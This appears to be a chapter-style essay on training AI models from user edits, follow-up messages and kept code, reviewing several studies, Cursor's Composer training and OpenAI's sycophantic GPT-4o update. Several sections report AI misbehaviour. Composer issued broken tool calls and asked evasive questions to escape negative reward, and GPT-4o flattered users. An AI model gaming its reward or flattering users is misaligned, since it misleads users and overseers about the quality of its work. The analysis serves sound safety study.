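Even after Cognition had fixed such problems, users disagreed. Some called a model "too aggressive", while others called the same model "not bold enough". GitHub heard both complaints about next edit suggestions. A reward like Cursor's can't satisfy both groups if it uses one threshold for everybody. Suppose one developer hardly notices bad suggestions and wants to see any suggestion with at least a 10% chance of being right, while another finds bad suggestions distracting and wants at least a 40% chance. A model trained with a 25% threshold hides some suggestions that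 the first developer wants and shows some that the second doesn't.

Cognition's solution was to let users choose how aggressive the model should be. GitHub has said it is exploring a model that adjusts automatically, based on which suggestions each developer accepts, dismisses or ignores. Users wouldn't have to find a setting, but the model could adjust the wrong way for developers who accept suggestions carelessly. It would show them more suggestions because their acceptance rate is high, and they would get more code that they hadn't checked.

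## Learning from later edits and from edits that persist

When a developer deletes a suggested age check and types a call to the project's shared function instead, the edit shows the code they wanted. Acceptances and rejections can't teach a model about code it never suggests. Several research groups have tried to train assistants on such edits, and Cursor has trained a coding agent on how users respond to its work.

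### What an edit shows

An edit shows what the user preferred to the original text, but its size doesn't reliably show how much was wrong. This is true of prose as well as the age check. Suppose someone wants to send the message "I can't do Monday, Tuesday or Friday." An assistant might offer either of these drafts.

| Draft | Problem | Edit distance | Distance ÷ length of draft |
|---|---|---|---|
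| I can do Monday, Tuesday or Friday. | Says the opposite | 2 | 5.7% |
| I can't do Mon, Tue or Fri. | Abbreviates the days | 10 | 37.0% |

The first draft would commit the sender to three days when they are busy, but adding an apostrophe and a "t" corrects it. The second draft has the right content in a slightly different format and takes five times as much typing to change. Under the 33% limit in GitHub's 2022 study, only the first draft would count as mostly unchanged. Counting words instead of characters doesn't help, since the first draft needs one changed word and the second needs three.

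Some real edits are large for similar reasons. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a small group of heavy editors removed, on average, more than 130 everyday terms and 140 clinical terms from AI-drafted medical notes. The researchers think these editors were probably restructuring whole drafts, although cutting that many clinical terms may also have removed content.

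### Inferring preferences from edits

Edit distance is still the usual measure of success in this research. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treat it as a cost that an assistant should reduce over time. Their method, CIPHER, repeats these steps for every new document:

1. It finds the most similar earlier documents, up to five of them, and retrieves the preference it inferred for each.
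2. A language model combines these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and adds it to the prompt.
3. The assistant writes a draft and the user edits it.
4. The cost is the edit distance, counted in tokens.
5. If the cost is small, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edit, and stores the answer.

The last step treats small edits separately because a language model asked why a user made no edit would conclude that the user has no preferences. CIPHER changes only the prompt, not the model, so users can read and correct the stored descriptions.

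Gao and colleagues tested the method on summarizing five kinds of document and writing emails from four kinds of notes. GPT-4 played the user, with a hidden preference for each kind of document, such as a playful story for young children when the source was a news article. It edited a draft only if it judged that the draft didn't satisfy the preference. The totals below are for 200 documents.

| Method | Tokens edited, summaries | Tokens edited, emails |
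|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One continually updated preference for everything | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Assistant given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using one preference for every document produced worse summaries than learning no preferences, presumably because someone who wants emojis in one kind of summary may want plain bullet points in another.

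Fewer edits didn't always mean that CIPHER had inferred the user's preference more accurately. The version that needed the least editing on emails inferred a preference closest to the correct one only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version was right 49% of the time but needed 50% more editing. The results varied a lot between runs, so this comparison is only suggestive.

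Gao and colleagues also ran two small checks with people. In the first, seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best competing method in 73.3% of comparisons. In the second, three people edited summaries, but the researchers told them which preference to apply, so the edits show whether people can follow a style instruction rather than whether CIPHER can discover what they want.

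### Does less editing mean a better draft?

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) examined this test and found that edit distance was a weak guide to how well an assistant knew the user's preferences, with a correlation of only −0.43. Drafts based on the same preferences could need very different amounts of editing. Because the simulated user edits only unsatisfactory drafts, a draft that meets 65% of the preferences can go unedited, just like one that meets them all.

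They also worried that the first draft influences the person editing it, so in their own test the user and the assistant write separately. Edit distance did even worse there, with a correlation of about zero, because two good emails can share few words. A language model's rating of how clearly a text showed each part of the preference did better, with a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of the inferred preference. But language models rated both the texts and the inferred preferences, and also simulated the user, so some of the agreement may come from their shared tendencies.

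Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, asked human participants to adapt ten AI summaries for either children or busy managers. Before editing each summary, participants rated how suitable it was. Edit distance correlated at −0.32 with these ratings, so it accounted for only about a tenth of their variation.

Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who didn't change the first summary, because they thought these people probably weren't taking the task seriously. An assistant that learns from how much users edit would have treated those 16 summaries as perfect. Edits shrank over time in only one group, which used a method that kept an updated list of preferences. But all eight people in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences, and their edits showed signs of fatigue, so smaller edits can mean that the user is getting tired.

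People may also leave a draft alone even when they have a strong reason to change it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a study of political and social opinions, researchers told participants to edit an AI paragraph until it reflected their own view. Edits were "much rarer and smaller" than the researchers had expected. The paragraphs may have already reflected participants' views, or they may have been good enough that people didn't bother to change them.

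### Three ways to train on the same edit

CIPHER leaves the model unchanged, but a company could train the model on edits. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that each edit can be used to train the model in three ways: to write the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the original, or to produce drafts that need little editing.

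The best way to learn from edits depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. Suppose someone wants an email to be shorter, friendlier and in bullet points, but only shortens it. The edited email is a poor example to copy because it still lacks two of the three things they wanted. But it is better than the draft, so a model can learn from comparing the two.

Misra and colleagues tested this with simulated users. "Strong" users edited for every preference, and "weak" users for only some. The table gives the average edit distance for summaries as a multiple of the draft's length. All the final tests used strong users.

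| Training | Edits from strong users | Edits from weak users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Copying worked well for thorough edits but hardly at all for partial ones. Comparing the two versions worked better than copying for partial edits, but was worse than no training for thorough ones. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries, though not always for emails. Models that learned from comparisons tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off these repetitions before measuring the drafts.

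The theory behind these methods has a more basic limitation, because it defines the ideal model in terms of edit cost:

ideal probability of a draft ∝ original probability × exp(−expected edit cost ÷ β).

Here β controls how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. Suppose β is 0.1 and the original model is equally likely to write either of the two messages about Monday, Tuesday and Friday. If the message that says the opposite of what the user means has an edit cost of 0.057 and the other has an edit cost of 0.370, the ideal model would be about 23 times as likely to write the first. A proof that training approaches this ideal therefore shows that training reduces editing, which is a different goal from writing what people want.

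### Edits based on facts the model didn't have

People also often add facts the assistant had no access to, and even a perfect measure of edits would not solve this problem. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical notes that an AI system drafted from recorded appointments and clinicians then edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned during the appointment.

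The edited note is what the doctor wanted, but the model could not have written it, so the edit is not evidence of misalignment under Chen and colleagues' definition for Codex. Training the model to copy the edit could be harmful, because the model may learn to include plausible test results even when it has seen none.

The real notes were private, so Jeong and colleagues tested this risk with hospital summaries from a public dataset. Three smaller models drafted the summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match what a clinician had written. After training on these edits, all three models covered more of the clinicians' medical content but made more unsupported statements. The average accuracy score for one model, Qwen, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

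The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to find and undo the unsupported edits before training. The models still improved in coverage and lost little or no accuracy. In a check of ten hospital stays, nurse practitioners thought in eight cases that the original model's summary was better supported than the summary from the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained on filtered edits was at least as good as the original in nine. The filter agreed with clinicians about which edits had support in only about 78% of the cases checked for one of the models. But these results are good evidence that companies shouldn't treat every edit as a correct answer.

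### Learning from what users write back

Users can also explain what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on the next message in a conversation. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains that they wanted only one word. The method shows the complaint to the same model and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its answer. The training signal for a token is

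log(probability after seeing the complaint ÷ probability before).

If the probability of continuing after "yes" falls from 60% to 6%, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the continuation less likely. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the signal is close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations, selected because they contained feedback. One model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its scores on writing, coding and knowledge tests also rose. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and the coding score fell slightly. These are benchmark results, so they don't show whether the people in the conversations would have preferred the trained models' answers.

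The researchers tested personalization with simulated users. After 50 interactions, a model judge preferred the adapted model's responses more than 85% of the time. The researchers warn that real users could steer a model toward unsafe behaviour through the same process, and that the method alone can't distinguish such feedback from ordinary corrections. The method also gets no information from users who are unhappy but don't reply.

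Few of these studies used real people for the part that matters most, which is learning what someone wants from their own reactions.

| Study | Who edited or replied |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, with small checks by people |
| Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues | GPT-4o, which wrote its own versions |
| Misra and colleagues | Two language models |
| Gröner and Chiou | 30 people, compared with GPT-4o |
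| Jeong and colleagues | Clinicians in the study of edits; GPT-5.5 in the training data |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Real users for general training; language models for personalization |

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, on interactions with its customers rather than with simulated users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it, and turns their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests the new version, and releases it if the results haven't become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fresh, as with Cursor's completion model, Tab.

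Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in live tests and reported these changes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. If they are relative changes, and 80% of edits persisted before, 81.8% would persist now. If 10% of users had sent a dissatisfied message before, about three fewer users in every 1,000 would send one now. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the margins of error or how long an edit must last to count. The faster responses may also have made some users less likely to complain.

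It is also unclear how independent these measures are from the reward. Daily Dose of DS, a machine learning site, gives kept edits and dissatisfied messages as examples of what Cursor rewards, but Cursor's own post lists them only as test results. If Cursor trains on them, an improvement shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for, and showing that users were better off would take other evidence.

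### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking during this training. The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer then began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never earned a negative reward.

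This can happen even though the discarded examples have no direct effect on the model. Suppose that on a hard task Composer makes a proper attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. Most of the attempts fail, and training on each failure makes another attempt less likely. Nothing makes broken calls less likely, and the two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

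In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. It received no penalty for code it didn't write, just as Tab received none when it showed nothing. This case was harder to recognize because clarifying questions can be useful.

Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but a quirk in the reward kept encouraging it to avoid editing. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

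This kind of avoidance can raise the share of edits that persist. Suppose an agent makes 600 easy edits, of which 90% persist, and 400 risky ones, of which 50% persist. Then 740 of 1,000 edits persist, or 74%. If the agent replaces half of the risky edits with questions, 640 of 800 persist, or 80%, even though users keep 100 fewer edits. Christiano's aligned assistant would also ask some questions, and the log could show the same question whether the assistant was aligned or avoiding risky edits.

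### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas they say that people trying to get work done "are less forgiving", and each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

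That condition assumes away most of the problem. Users can expose a hack only if they notice the failure and the reward records their reaction. Both are likely when an agent puts a button in the wrong place and the developer immediately complains. In other cases, at least one is missing:

- Developers may well have noticed when Composer's commands failed, but Cursor discarded those examples, so their reactions couldn't correct the model.
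- A developer who gives up and closes the editor may leave no message for the reward to count.
- Developers often miss security flaws and false reports that tests have passed, and may keep the code because of them.
- At the time of the post, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears six weeks later would come too late.

Cursor's examples give the claim only limited support. Both hacks arose during live training, and Cursor says it found the second through its own monitoring. Fixing them required staff who knew what to look for and were willing to change the reward.

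Reward hacking happens in simulations too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model sometimes started putting long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. Cursor also reports that training the later Composer 2.5 on large numbers of artificial tasks led to unexpected hacks. So real users may well catch some problems that a simulation misses, especially misunderstandings of their requests, but a simulation can include hidden tests for errors that users don't notice. Cursor could compare the two kinds of training by having reviewers examine a random sample of edits that persisted under each and count the unreported failures.

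### When users liked the flattery

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows that real users can also reward the wrong behaviour. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too focused on pleasing people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

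Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those positive signals and later described the decision as "the wrong call". It finished the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

This episode partly supports Cursor's argument, since user feedback after the release helped OpenAI recognize the problem within days. But users' reactions had also contributed to the model's training and the decision to release it. Flattery may be less effective at getting users to keep code edits, because a program can fail however pleasant the agent is. This protection is weaker for advice or opinions, because there is no program to run.

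OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people enjoy an answer and later regret following it. It would help less when the assistant has changed what they think, as the biased writing assistants did.
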